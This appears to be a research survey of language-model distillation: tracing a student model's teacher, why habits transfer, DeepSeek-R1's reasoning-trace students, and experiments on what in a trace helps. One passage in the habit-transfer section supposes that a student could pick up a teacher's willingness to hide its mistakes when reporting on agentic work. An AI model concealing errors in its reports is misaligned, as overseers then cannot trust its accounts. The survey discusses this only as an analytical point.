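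### Better ways to identify a teacher

A model's writing habits are better evidence of which model it imitated than the name it gives itself. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tested several ways to trace a student model's teacher and found that patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech were more useful than word counts. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built on this result in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They count sequences of three to five parts of speech, discard those that all candidate teachers use about equally, and check whether the student is unusually close to one candidate.

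The test covered twelve public models descended from two Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Other groups had trained these models further, using no more text from R1 for ten of the twelve. The method picked R1 for all twelve but for neither of the original Qwen base models. R1's sentence patterns had survived the later training, including reinforcement learning.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model's teacher by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself. The method measures how much the probability of each teacher's text rose between the two versions. A high probability alone doesn't show that the student trained on a teacher's text, because some teachers write text that almost any model can predict easily. In controlled tests with 19 students, the comparison identified the right teacher almost every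 time. Using the student's raw probabilities alone never identified the right teacher for students of Qwen or GPT-OSS.

The comparison needs a version of the model from before the distillation, which an outsider may not have, and it can fail even with one. When Jang and colleagues tried it on their twelve R1 descendants, it identified R1 every time from mathematical answers but at most four times from conversation. Their own method is less reliable when the candidates include closely related models, and further SFT can erase the traces of an earlier teacher. They warn against treating a match as conclusive proof of how a developer trained a model.

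### Why habits pass so easily

A verbal habit appears in nearly every training example, while any one fact appears rarely. In the strong version of the clarifying-question experiment, the student was trained on about 2,700 answers that ended with a question, and each one pushed its weights in roughly the same direction. The base model could already write questions, so training only had to make one more likely at the end of an answer. But chat transcripts might mention the capital of Tanzania once or not at all, and learning it does not help the student with the capital of Kazakhstan.

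This frequency account fits how quickly the 2023 imitators won over crowd workers. It also fits Yang and colleagues' results, since every student model produced more questions when more of its training answers contained them. But frequency is not the only influence. In the strong version, the question appeared equally often in the training data for Qwen and Gemma, yet the two ended up 40 points apart. The statement was about as frequent as the rarer question but transferred less well, perhaps because its wording and position varied more. No experiment here compares a habit with a fact that appears equally often, which would be the most direct test.

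On this account, dataset size matters for rare traits. The table shows how many examples of a trait a student would see on average in answer sets of three sizes. The smallest is the size of Yang and colleagues' training set, the next is about the size of the Berkeley team's ShareGPT collection, and the largest matches the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

| Share of the teacher's answers with the trait | 3,009 answers | 50,000 answers | 12.1 million answers |
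|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2,708 | 45,000 | 10.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 50 | 12,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.003 | 0.05 | 12 |

If a trait appears in one answer in a thousand, there is a 5% chance that a set of 3,009 answers contains no examples of it. An academic experiment could easily miss a trait that would pass to the student in a commercial training run. But if the teacher shows the trait at random, even a student trained on unlimited data should show it in only about one answer in a thousand, unless it overshoots as OLMo did.

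The prediction is different for a trait that is rare only because the situations that reveal it are rare. Few users ask a chatbot who made it, but ChatGPT nearly always gives those who do the same answer. A student can learn that answer from a modest number of examples because the rest of the training text hardly ever contradicts it. A willingness to hide mistakes could be learned in the same way. Even many responses to requests for recipes and cover letters would teach the student little about it, because the teacher has little opportunity to show it there. Transcripts in which the teacher acts as an agent, repeatedly breaks things and has to report on its work would teach the student much more.

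The frequency account also implies that a developer can stop a trait from passing to the imitating model by deleting every example that shows it. This doesn't work for subliminal learning, where no examples visibly show the trait.

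## Distilling reasoning traces

The chat transcripts of 2023 mostly showed a teacher's finished answers. Reasoning traces also include the teacher's false starts, checks and changes of plan, which appear in nearly every example, just as verbal habits do. By 2025, students trained on such traces were gaining far more in mathematics and programming than the models trained to imitate ChatGPT had.

### From short rationales to long traces

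In 2022, researchers found that large models solved more hard problems when prompted to write intermediate steps. Even adding the words "Let's think step by step" helped. Several groups then trained small models on such steps, known as rationales, written by a large model. Kajitsuka and colleagues cite six papers of this kind from 2023. Orca, a Microsoft student model trained on GPT-4's explanations as well as its answers, followed in June 2023, the month after the Berkeley team's preprint. In a related method, STaR, a model is trained on those of its own solutions that reach the right answer, so it needs no larger teacher.

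The teachers improved greatly in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to reason at length. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Nature version of the paper, describes how DeepSeek rewarded a base model for correct final answers in the required format and left the reasoning to the model. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American contest for strong school students, and its traces grew steadily longer. The traces of this first model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training to make R1.

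### The procedure

DeepSeek used the same general method as earlier groups, on a much larger scale. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company collected problems with checkable answers, and the teacher attempted each one several times. When a simple program could not check the teacher's answer, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek kept the correct attempts and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

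One problem in the set defines $S_n$ as the smallest possible value of $\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$ for positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to 17, and asks which $n$ makes $S_n$ a whole number. The teacher first treats each square root as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, then switches to calculus and gets $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. It writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", rechecks its steps and finds no mistake. It then calls the whole number $m$ and factorizes to get $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$. The only factors that work are 1 and 289, so $n$ is 12, and the checking program looks only at this final answer.

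The student then trains by SFT on every token of the surviving text. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, and only a few of those are the final answer, so the student trains almost entirely on the reasoning.

Discarding a teacher's wrong attempts gives the student better examples than the teacher produces on average. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts. With eight attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, and the student trains only on the successes. But this filter also keeps traces that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

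### DeepSeek-R1's students

The training set had 804,745 examples, or about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly thirty times as much text as the Berkeley team's largest training set. Almost half of the examples were mathematics and about a quarter were code. About 178,000 were general, including creative writing, role-play and factual questions. DeepSeek says it generated the set with R1, but the reasoning examples came from a version saved partway through R1's training, and some of the general examples came from DeepSeek-V3's training data. DeepSeek also used the set to train R1.

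DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on this text. It gave them no RL afterwards, so they also did not get the safety training in R1's last round. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

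| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
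| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without long traces, which explains part of the students' lead in mathematics. GPT-4o would not have matched the students with more attempts, because taking its most common answer out of 64 raised its AIME score only to 13.4%.

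DeepSeek's comparison omits the six models' scores before distillation. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and got 16.8% on AIME 2024 and 34.9% on GPQA Diamond. Measured from those scores, DeepSeek's 32B student closed about 89% of the gap to R1 on AIME and 74% on GPQA. These shares are rough because the two groups sampled answers differently and a base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Even so, they are far higher than those of the 2023 students trained on general chat, for which closing a third of the gap on MMLU was a good result.

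Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2025) that January, was surprised that it took only about 800,000 good samples to turn other models into reasoners. He expected people to use R1's output to do this.

### Imitation or reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could learn to reason as well through RL as by imitating R1. It trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B by RL for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while a student of the same size that had imitated R1 scored 72.6%. The student also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and 7 on GPQA Diamond. On MATH-500, where both scored above 90%, its lead was under 3 points.

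This is good evidence that imitation was more efficient than RL for a model of this size. It doesn't show that imitation can replace RL, because R1's traces exist only because DeepSeek ran RL on a model with 671 billion parameters. The small student got the results of that training without repeating it. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters had failed to produce meaningful gains on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did better, reaching 22.3%, but the 7B student reached 55.5%.

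All six students scored below R1 on all four tests. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

### A thousand examples or fewer

Two projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, trained on only a small number of carefully chosen problems and traces and still reported large gains. Hu and colleagues point out that both started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, which had probably been trained with RL, so its developer may already have taught it some of the reasoning skill.

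In their work on identifying teachers, Rawat and colleagues trained a true base model, Gemma-3-4B, on s1's problems. Traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, cut off at 2,048 tokens, raised the student's GSM8K score from 38.1 to 53.4 and its MATH-500 score from 23.6 to 29.4. A thousand problems from another collection, OMI-2, gave nearly the same scores (51.2 and 27.6). s1's careful selection of problems therefore seems to have mattered little here, although the short traces and small student may have hidden its benefits.

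Hu and colleagues collected one R1 answer to each of 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on all the answers five times over, without removing the 15% or so that were wrong. They then compared the student with three models that other groups had built from the same base using only RL.

| Training | Problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per answer (AIME 2024) |
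|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 16.8 | 8.3 | 34.9 | 1,148 |
| RL (SimpleRL) | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 48.4 | 1,182 |
| RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 10,174 |
| RL (DAPO) | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 48.7 | 7,916 |
| R1's traces | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 13,975 |

The problem counts exaggerate the contrast, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because each of the 920 problems came with a complete worked attempt by a much stronger model. But the student can't simply have memorized the answers, because its score rose by 42 points on the 2025 contest, which took place after Qwen2.5 came out. The final version of the study, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026), published at the language-processing conference ACL, reports using fewer than 920 examples.

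DeepSeek's 32B student was trained on about 870 times as many examples and scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The smaller dataset gave about four fifths of the improvement, and the two students were only 2 points apart on GPQA Diamond. The result also casts some doubt on the need to discard wrong answers, but the study did not include a student trained only on correct ones, so filtering might still have helped.

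### Strong teachers and small students

A student model sometimes learns less from a strong teacher than from a weaker one closer to its own level. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known example, from Yuetai Li and colleagues' *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), in which small students did better with short traces from smaller teachers than with long ones.

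Kajitsuka and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice. Yuetai Li's team kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which isolates the quality of the reasoning but discards the extra correct answers a stronger teacher supplies. Kajitsuka and colleagues let each teacher keep all its correct answers. They used 15 puzzle-like tasks on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points, and looked for cases where the weaker teacher produced better students among the smallest student models.

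With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, signs of a capacity gap appeared on eight of the eleven tasks where distillation worked. With two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one writing short traces and the other long ones, they appeared on only two of ten, so long traces did little to hinder learning. On the tasks where the teachers' own scores differed most, such as sorting words and closing nested brackets, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples, and its students did as well or better. Each task's test had only about 100 questions, and most results come from a single training run, so the counts across tasks are more reliable than the result for any one task.

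The effect also depends on the stage of training. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026), which covers a family of small distilled models, reports that in pretraining, a mid-sized teacher, Mistral Small 3.1, produced better students than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, the students did benefit from a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3.1.

### Tasks unlike the training problems

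Hu and colleagues trained their student only on mathematics, yet its score on GPQA Diamond's science questions rose from 34.9% to 60.0%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the same base model without a teacher, reached 57.7%. Most of the student's gain therefore probably came from learning to work through a question at length and give a usable answer, using scientific knowledge the base model already had, rather than from learning science from R1.

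A student's skill can also be uneven. DeepSeek's 1.5B student beat GPT-4o by 9 points on MATH-500 but solved only about half as many programming problems, even though a quarter of its training examples were code. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It is probably also weak at conversation, because nearly all the training examples consist of one question and one answer, and DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1 itself in longer exchanges.

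Distillation can fail even on tasks that look suitable. Kajitsuka and colleagues tried it on 15 tasks and found little benefit or some harm on four or five of them, including spotting formal fallacies, with the number depending on the teachers. They suggest first testing both models on a task with a few worked examples, and distilling only if the teacher leads by about 30 points. None of the mathematics tests on which their students got worse would have met that condition.

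### Practice in 2026

Training on text that a teacher wrote beforehand, often called off-policy distillation, gives a student no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites this as the reason for on-policy distillation, and some developers now use the two methods one after the other.

Alibaba used both stages in its 2025 Qwen3 family. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model learned to reason without RL, through off-policy and then on-policy distillation from the family's 235-billion-parameter model. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba said this took about a tenth of the computing time that RL would take and gave better results. A teacher model can give feedback on every token, while RL usually gives one score for a whole attempt.

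Researchers follow a similar pattern. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) first trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an equal mix of the hard and soft losses on 20,000 solutions from OpenThoughts3, a large public collection of traces from a 2025 study by Guha and colleagues. The student then writes four answers to each of 50,000 further prompts, and a 30-billion-parameter teacher scores them token by token.

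Developers of several of 2026's largest models also use on-policy distillation to combine the skills of separate experts in one model. Hugging Face describes how the teams behind DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra train each expert by RL in a field such as mathematics or code, then use all the experts to teach a single student. These teachers are usually no bigger than the student and often share its base model.

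The R1 students' scores are now well out of date. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for models of similar sizes. In the two columns below, the GPQA Diamond scores come from the same test, but the AIME scores come from different years' contests.

| Approximate size | R1 student, January 2025 (GPQA / AIME 2024) | Gemma 4, July 2026 (GPQA / AIME 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion | 49.1 / 55.5 | 58.6 / 42.5 |
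| 12–14 billion | 59.1 / 69.7 | 78.8 / 77.5 |
| 31–32 billion | 62.1 / 72.6 | 84.3 / 89.2 |

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 beats R1 on GPQA Diamond, by 78.8% to 71.5%, with under a fiftieth of the parameters. It is uncertain how much of this comes from distillation. Google reports only that post-training resembled Gemma 3's, which relied on a large teacher, and Hugging Face infers from this that Gemma 4 had one too. The evidence is more direct for DASD-4B-Thinking, an Alibaba Cloud model trained on a teacher's responses. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* that it outperforms several larger models, including some with 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, science and code.

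## Why reasoning traces taught more than chat transcripts

DeepSeek's students differed from the 2023 imitators of ChatGPT in at least five ways. Their training text showed how the teacher reached its answers, DeepSeek had filtered out wrong answers, and most of the examples were mathematics or code. The students also started from better base models and wrote much longer answers, which gave them more computation per problem. Any of these differences might explain why the students gained so much more capability, but DeepSeek's results don't show which ones mattered because all five changed together. Later experiments varied one or two at a time, which makes their effects easier to separate.

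### Showing the procedure

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged reasoning traces in various ways to see which parts a student needs. Their teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They started with 4,618 correct answers to mathematics problems. Each answer contained the teacher's reasoning, with its false starts and checks, followed by a tidy step-by-step solution. The table shows students' average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

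| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7 |
| Intact answers | 66.3 |
| Answers that end in a wrong result | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Reasoning steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Reasoning removed, tidy solution kept | 49.5 |
| Reasoning steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 |

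Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so differences of three or four points may be chance. But the student trained only on tidy solutions scored 17 points below the one trained on everything, and below its own score before training. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 were mostly tidy. Tidy solutions do show a procedure, so the useful part seems to be how the teacher detects that an approach has failed and tries another.

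Traces also helped a web agent, a model that operates websites by clicking and typing. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro carry out tasks on six websites and trained a Qwen student with 9 billion parameters on the successful attempts. The student's success rate on new tasks from the same sites rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. A student trained on Gemini's actions without its reasoning reached only 33.6%, so three quarters of the gain disappeared. With 381 test tasks, the 7.9-point gap between the two students is a little over two standard errors.

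*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) tests a different question, although its result looks like further support. It compared two teachers of the same size, a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and Meta's ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each teacher summarized and labelled about 400 news articles, and a Qwen student with 0.6 billion parameters trained on the results. Three other models then marked the students' summaries of 93 new articles against a checklist. Students of the reasoning teacher scored 18.7 points higher than the untrained model, and students of the ordinary teacher scored 0.6 points higher.

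Chaganti trained both groups of students on final answers alone, so neither saw any reasoning. The reasoning teacher wrote better summaries by the checklist's standards, scoring 88.6% against the ordinary teacher's 68.8%, and the students' scores differed by nearly as much. Chaganti credits the teacher's ability to reason, but R1's influence on the teacher's prose could have had the same effect. The result shows that students can learn a skill from final answers alone when the task is narrow and the teacher is clearly better at it. The advantage was mainly in specificity. Students of the ordinary teacher wrote summaries that were slightly more faithful to the articles, though the difference was not significant.

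### Filtering out wrong answers

Filtering out wrong answers seems to matter less than one would expect. Li, Cao and colleagues' student model kept about two thirds of its improvement when every training example ended in a wrong result. A long trace can contain many correct steps before the error that makes its answer wrong. In the web-agent study, skipping the filter lowered the success rate from 41.5% to 37.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 were not all wrong, so the lack of a filter can't explain why the Berkeley student models gained so little from them.

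Traces with correct answers can also differ greatly in their value as training data. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems. They kept only traces with correct answers, trained four base models on each teacher's set, and averaged the models' scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

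| Base model | Trained on R1 | Trained on GPT-OSS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 | 4.8 |

The two teachers, R1 and GPT-OSS, are about equally good at mathematics, but they reason differently. Li, Xi and colleagues had another model label each step in their traces. In R1's traces, 33% of steps proposed a new approach, compared with 23% in GPT-OSS's, and R1 more often followed one proposal with another without working out either. Students learned this pattern from R1. On AIME problems, the Qwen3-8B student of R1 was more likely than the student of GPT-OSS to move from one proposal straight to another, and it sometimes returned to ideas it had already abandoned.

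To test whether this habit is harmful, the researchers ranked R1's traces by how many steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the fewest such steps raised its average from 57.4 to 59.6, while training on the other half lowered it to 56.2. This is good evidence that excessive branching hurts performance, though filtering closed less than half of the 5.3-point gap between teachers. The rest of the gap may come from branching that the filter missed or from something else in GPT-OSS's reasoning.

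### Training on a few kinds of task

Training on a single task can produce a large improvement without any traces. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gave small models a list of dated facts and asked where a person was employed while also working somewhere else. Training on 3,798 such questions with only the final answers raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 6% to 60%. Some of that rise must come from learning the expected form of the answer. In Chaganti's experiment, two or three examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 56.3 to 70.2, most of the gain that distillation achieved.

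Concentration therefore helps explain why the Berkeley team's trivia questions worked better than its general chat. But it can't fully explain why traces worked, because the tidy solutions used by Li, Cao and colleagues came from the same mathematics problems as the full answers and still made the student worse.

Concentrated training can also improve performance on tasks it doesn't cover. Lù and Reddy's student rose from 33.3% to 51.5% on basic tasks in ServiceNow, a business platform that was not among the six training sites. But performance on other tasks can get worse. Training Li, Cao and colleagues' student on 17,000 R1 traces left its MMLU score and its ability to follow instructions almost unchanged, but lowered its score for school mathematics in several languages from 42.3 to 33.7.

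### Starting from a better base model

The Berkeley team thought a better base model would help more than further imitation, and some of the evidence from traces supports this. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained eight different students on the same 17,000 traces, seven improved noticeably, but by very different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B gained only marginally on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. For the 32-billion-parameter student, LoRA, which trains fewer than 5% as many parameters as full retraining, worked about as well. The researchers take this as a sign that the student was learning how to organize its reasoning rather than acquiring much new knowledge.

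But Llama-3.1-8B did far better in Li, Xi and colleagues' experiment, which used about thirty times as many traces. It was 20 points behind Qwen2.5-7B after training on R1's traces, but only 4 points behind after training on GPT-OSS's. A base model that looks incapable of learning to reason may just need more examples or a different teacher. Training the original LLaMA on these traces would be a useful test, since it was weaker than any of the students here.

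A mismatch between the teacher's and student's styles may also matter. *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, a 2026 study, found that small models could learn less from a stronger model's polished mathematical answers than from answers they had written themselves. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that training on another model's answers forces a model out of the reasoning style it learned through reinforcement learning. This doesn't explain the 2023 results, because LLaMA had received no reinforcement learning. Familiar text isn't always better, either. Li, Xi and colleagues' student models predicted R1's traces much more easily than GPT-OSS's, but learned less from them.

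### Writing longer answers

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer answer lets it do more computation on a problem. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, training on intact traces lengthened the student's AIME answers from about 800 tokens to 16,000. The student trained on tidy solutions did not get this extra computation, which could account for some of its poor score. A difference in computation could also explain part of the web-agent result if the student trained without reasoning wrote less of it.

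Longer answers do not improve a student's scores if the reasoning is incoherent. Students trained on traces with shuffled steps wrote even longer answers than those trained on intact traces, yet they scored no better than the untrained model. Over 92% of their answers opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Longer answers do help a student that can use them. When Li, Xi and colleagues raised the limit on answers from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens, the average score of their R1-trained Qwen2.5-7B student rose from 49.5 to 54.9.

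The same goes for the length of the training examples. Removing the longest fifth of R1's traces lowered Qwen3-8B's average by 2.9 points, perhaps because those traces covered the hardest problems. But in the web-agent study, Gemini completed more tasks on all six sites when the researchers reduced its thinking budget.

### Structure against content

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The claim about structure is well supported, but the claim about content goes too far, since a student trained on traces whose digits were all random scored only 2.7.

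Probability can explain the sudden collapse between 70% and 100%. When random digits replace 70% of the originals, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, because one in ten replacements is correct by chance. Each wrong digit appears 7% of the time, so a student that learned these frequencies would still find the right digit the most probable. When the researchers replace every digit, all ten become equally likely, and the student can learn only to write digits at random. On this reading, students tolerate errors in a trace as long as the errors aren't consistent with each other.

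Changing the structure also damages the content. A step taken from a combinatorics problem makes no sense in a geometry proof, and a shuffled step may use a number that hasn't been calculated yet. A more careful conclusion would be that student models can learn from traces with many local mistakes, but each step has to follow from the ones before it.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, describe a similar result in terms of style. They identified patterns of structure and wording in successful traces and built a synthetic set that reproduced them. Students trained on the synthetic traces performed about as well as students trained on real ones, even when some of the patterns led to wrong answers. Students do pick up the wording. Hu, Lu and colleagues trained a student on 920 problems and found that its use of logical connectors and humanlike expressions closely resembled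 R1's. But Li, Cao and colleagues found that removing such words from training made little difference. What Lippmann and Yang call style also includes the order in which a model proposes, checks and revises, and this is probably the part that helps students perform well.

### Traces that are wrong or hard to follow

Bhambri and colleagues give the sceptics stronger evidence. They trained students on bare answers and also on short traces that named the type of question and the relevant fact. Every example had the right final answer, but in one version the trace named the wrong type and fact.

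| Test and student | No trace | Correct trace | Incorrect trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated facts, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Dated facts, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Dated facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web search questions, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Web search questions, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in three of the five rows, but clearly beat having no trace in only one. The researchers argue that a student can learn the form of a trace while ignoring its meaning. They also found no significant link between writing a correct trace and answering correctly among students that learned from incorrect traces. That is unsurprising, since these students had learned to write a wrong trace before a right answer.

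The traces in this experiment followed a fixed template, and the two smaller students' traces averaged between 34 and 85 tokens, depending on the test. Answering the questions took little more than finding a fact in a passage. The results are therefore weak evidence about a 10,000-token attempt at a competition problem. But they show that a correct final answer does not guarantee that the reasoning before it produced the answer.

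The same study compared full R1 traces with summaries, explanations and the templated correct traces. Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, yet people found these traces the hardest to follow. In groups of 25, participants rated their interpretability at about 3.4 out of 5, compared with about 4.8 for the templated traces. The best text for training a model may therefore be a poor explanation for a person.

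Yang, Huang and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* that small models' gains in mathematics after supervised fine-tuning come more from imitating the expected format than from understanding. This is plausible for a base model that doesn't know how to present an answer, but it is a poor explanation of Li, Cao and colleagues' best result on AIME 2024, because their student model was already a trained assistant. Training it on 17,000 R1 traces raised its score from 16.7% to 56.7%.

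### Matching effort to difficulty

People take longer to solve harder problems, and R1 writes longer reasoning for them. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepSeek's six student models learned to do the same. The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about someone who copies the way people walk in Handan, does it badly and forgets how to walk normally. The researchers compared the length of the models' reasoning on arithmetic, logic and other reasoning problems with the time people had needed to solve them.

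The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its students and 0.53 for the assistant models that served as the students' baseline, so distillation seems to have made the match worse. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens for each unit of accuracy. Hu, Peng and colleagues suggest that R1 learned through reinforcement learning when a long trace was worth writing, whereas SFT taught the students to copy filler and crucial steps alike, without teaching them when to stop.

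This is one of the clearest cases of a student copying how reasoning looks but missing part of how it works. Still, the students were more accurate than the baseline models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%. The two correlations are also not quite comparable, because the baselines' token counts covered the whole answer while the students' covered only the reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues' student did adjust its effort between benchmarks, writing about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 16,000 on the much harder AIME. Students may be able to tell a school exercise from a competition problem without ranking the problems within a set as R1 does.

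### New ability or existing skill

A student that solves more problems after distillation may have gained a new ability, or it may only use an old one more reliably. One way to investigate is to give the untrained model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

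A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Distillation that raised its single-attempt success rate to 81% would be very useful, but the model could already find the solution with repeated attempts.

Li, Cao and colleagues ran this comparison on OlympiadBench, counting a problem as solved if any of the original model's attempts was right. With one attempt per problem, a distilled student solved as many problems as the same model had solved before distillation with 2 to 16 attempts. Models that improved little with repeated attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also improved little with distillation. Both findings suggest that distillation mostly brought out abilities the models already had.

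The comparison has two weaknesses. A model can reach a right answer by luck or bad reasoning, particularly over many attempts, so pass@k may overstate what it could do before training. The researchers also tried repeated sampling only on the untrained models. If a distilled student still solved more problems than its untrained version when both had hundreds of attempts, that would suggest a new ability. Llama-3.1-8B's later results make this seem possible. It solved under 10% of OlympiadBench problems with eight attempts before training, but 53.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt after training on GPT-OSS's traces. The tests differ, but both consist of hard competition problems.

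### Tracing sentences to teacher or student

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, look for the source of a student's reasoning one sentence at a time. The distilled student first answers a new problem. The researchers then feed its answer to the teacher and to the student as it was before training, and calculate how probable each model finds each sentence. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they use the geometric mean:

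$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\right)$$

If the teacher, the original student and the distilled student all give a sentence nearly the same probability, it counts as shared. Otherwise, it counts as the teacher's if the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than a threshold, such as 0.1, and as the student's if the reverse is true. If the teacher's and original student's probabilities are close but the distilled student's is different, the sentence counts as boosted. For example, if the teacher and the original student both give a sentence a probability of 0.3 and the distilled student gives it 0.6, distillation has made the student more likely to write something it could already write.

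Teacher and boosted sentences together made up over 70% of the text on average in the distilled models that Liu and colleagues studied. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the student analyses the question and plans, and they appeared more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Boosted sentences appeared more often in wrong answers in the two smaller students, but in a model from the LIMO project, boosted sentences late in an answer were associated with correct answers. So distillation passed on the teacher's patterns and also strengthened the student's own, including some associated with wrong answers.

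The method can't fully separate ability from style. If R1 tends to restate a question in a chatty way and the original student doesn't, that restatement will count as a teacher sentence even if it doesn't help solve the problem. The link between teacher sentences and correct answers could also arise because easier problems give the student more chances to follow familiar patterns.

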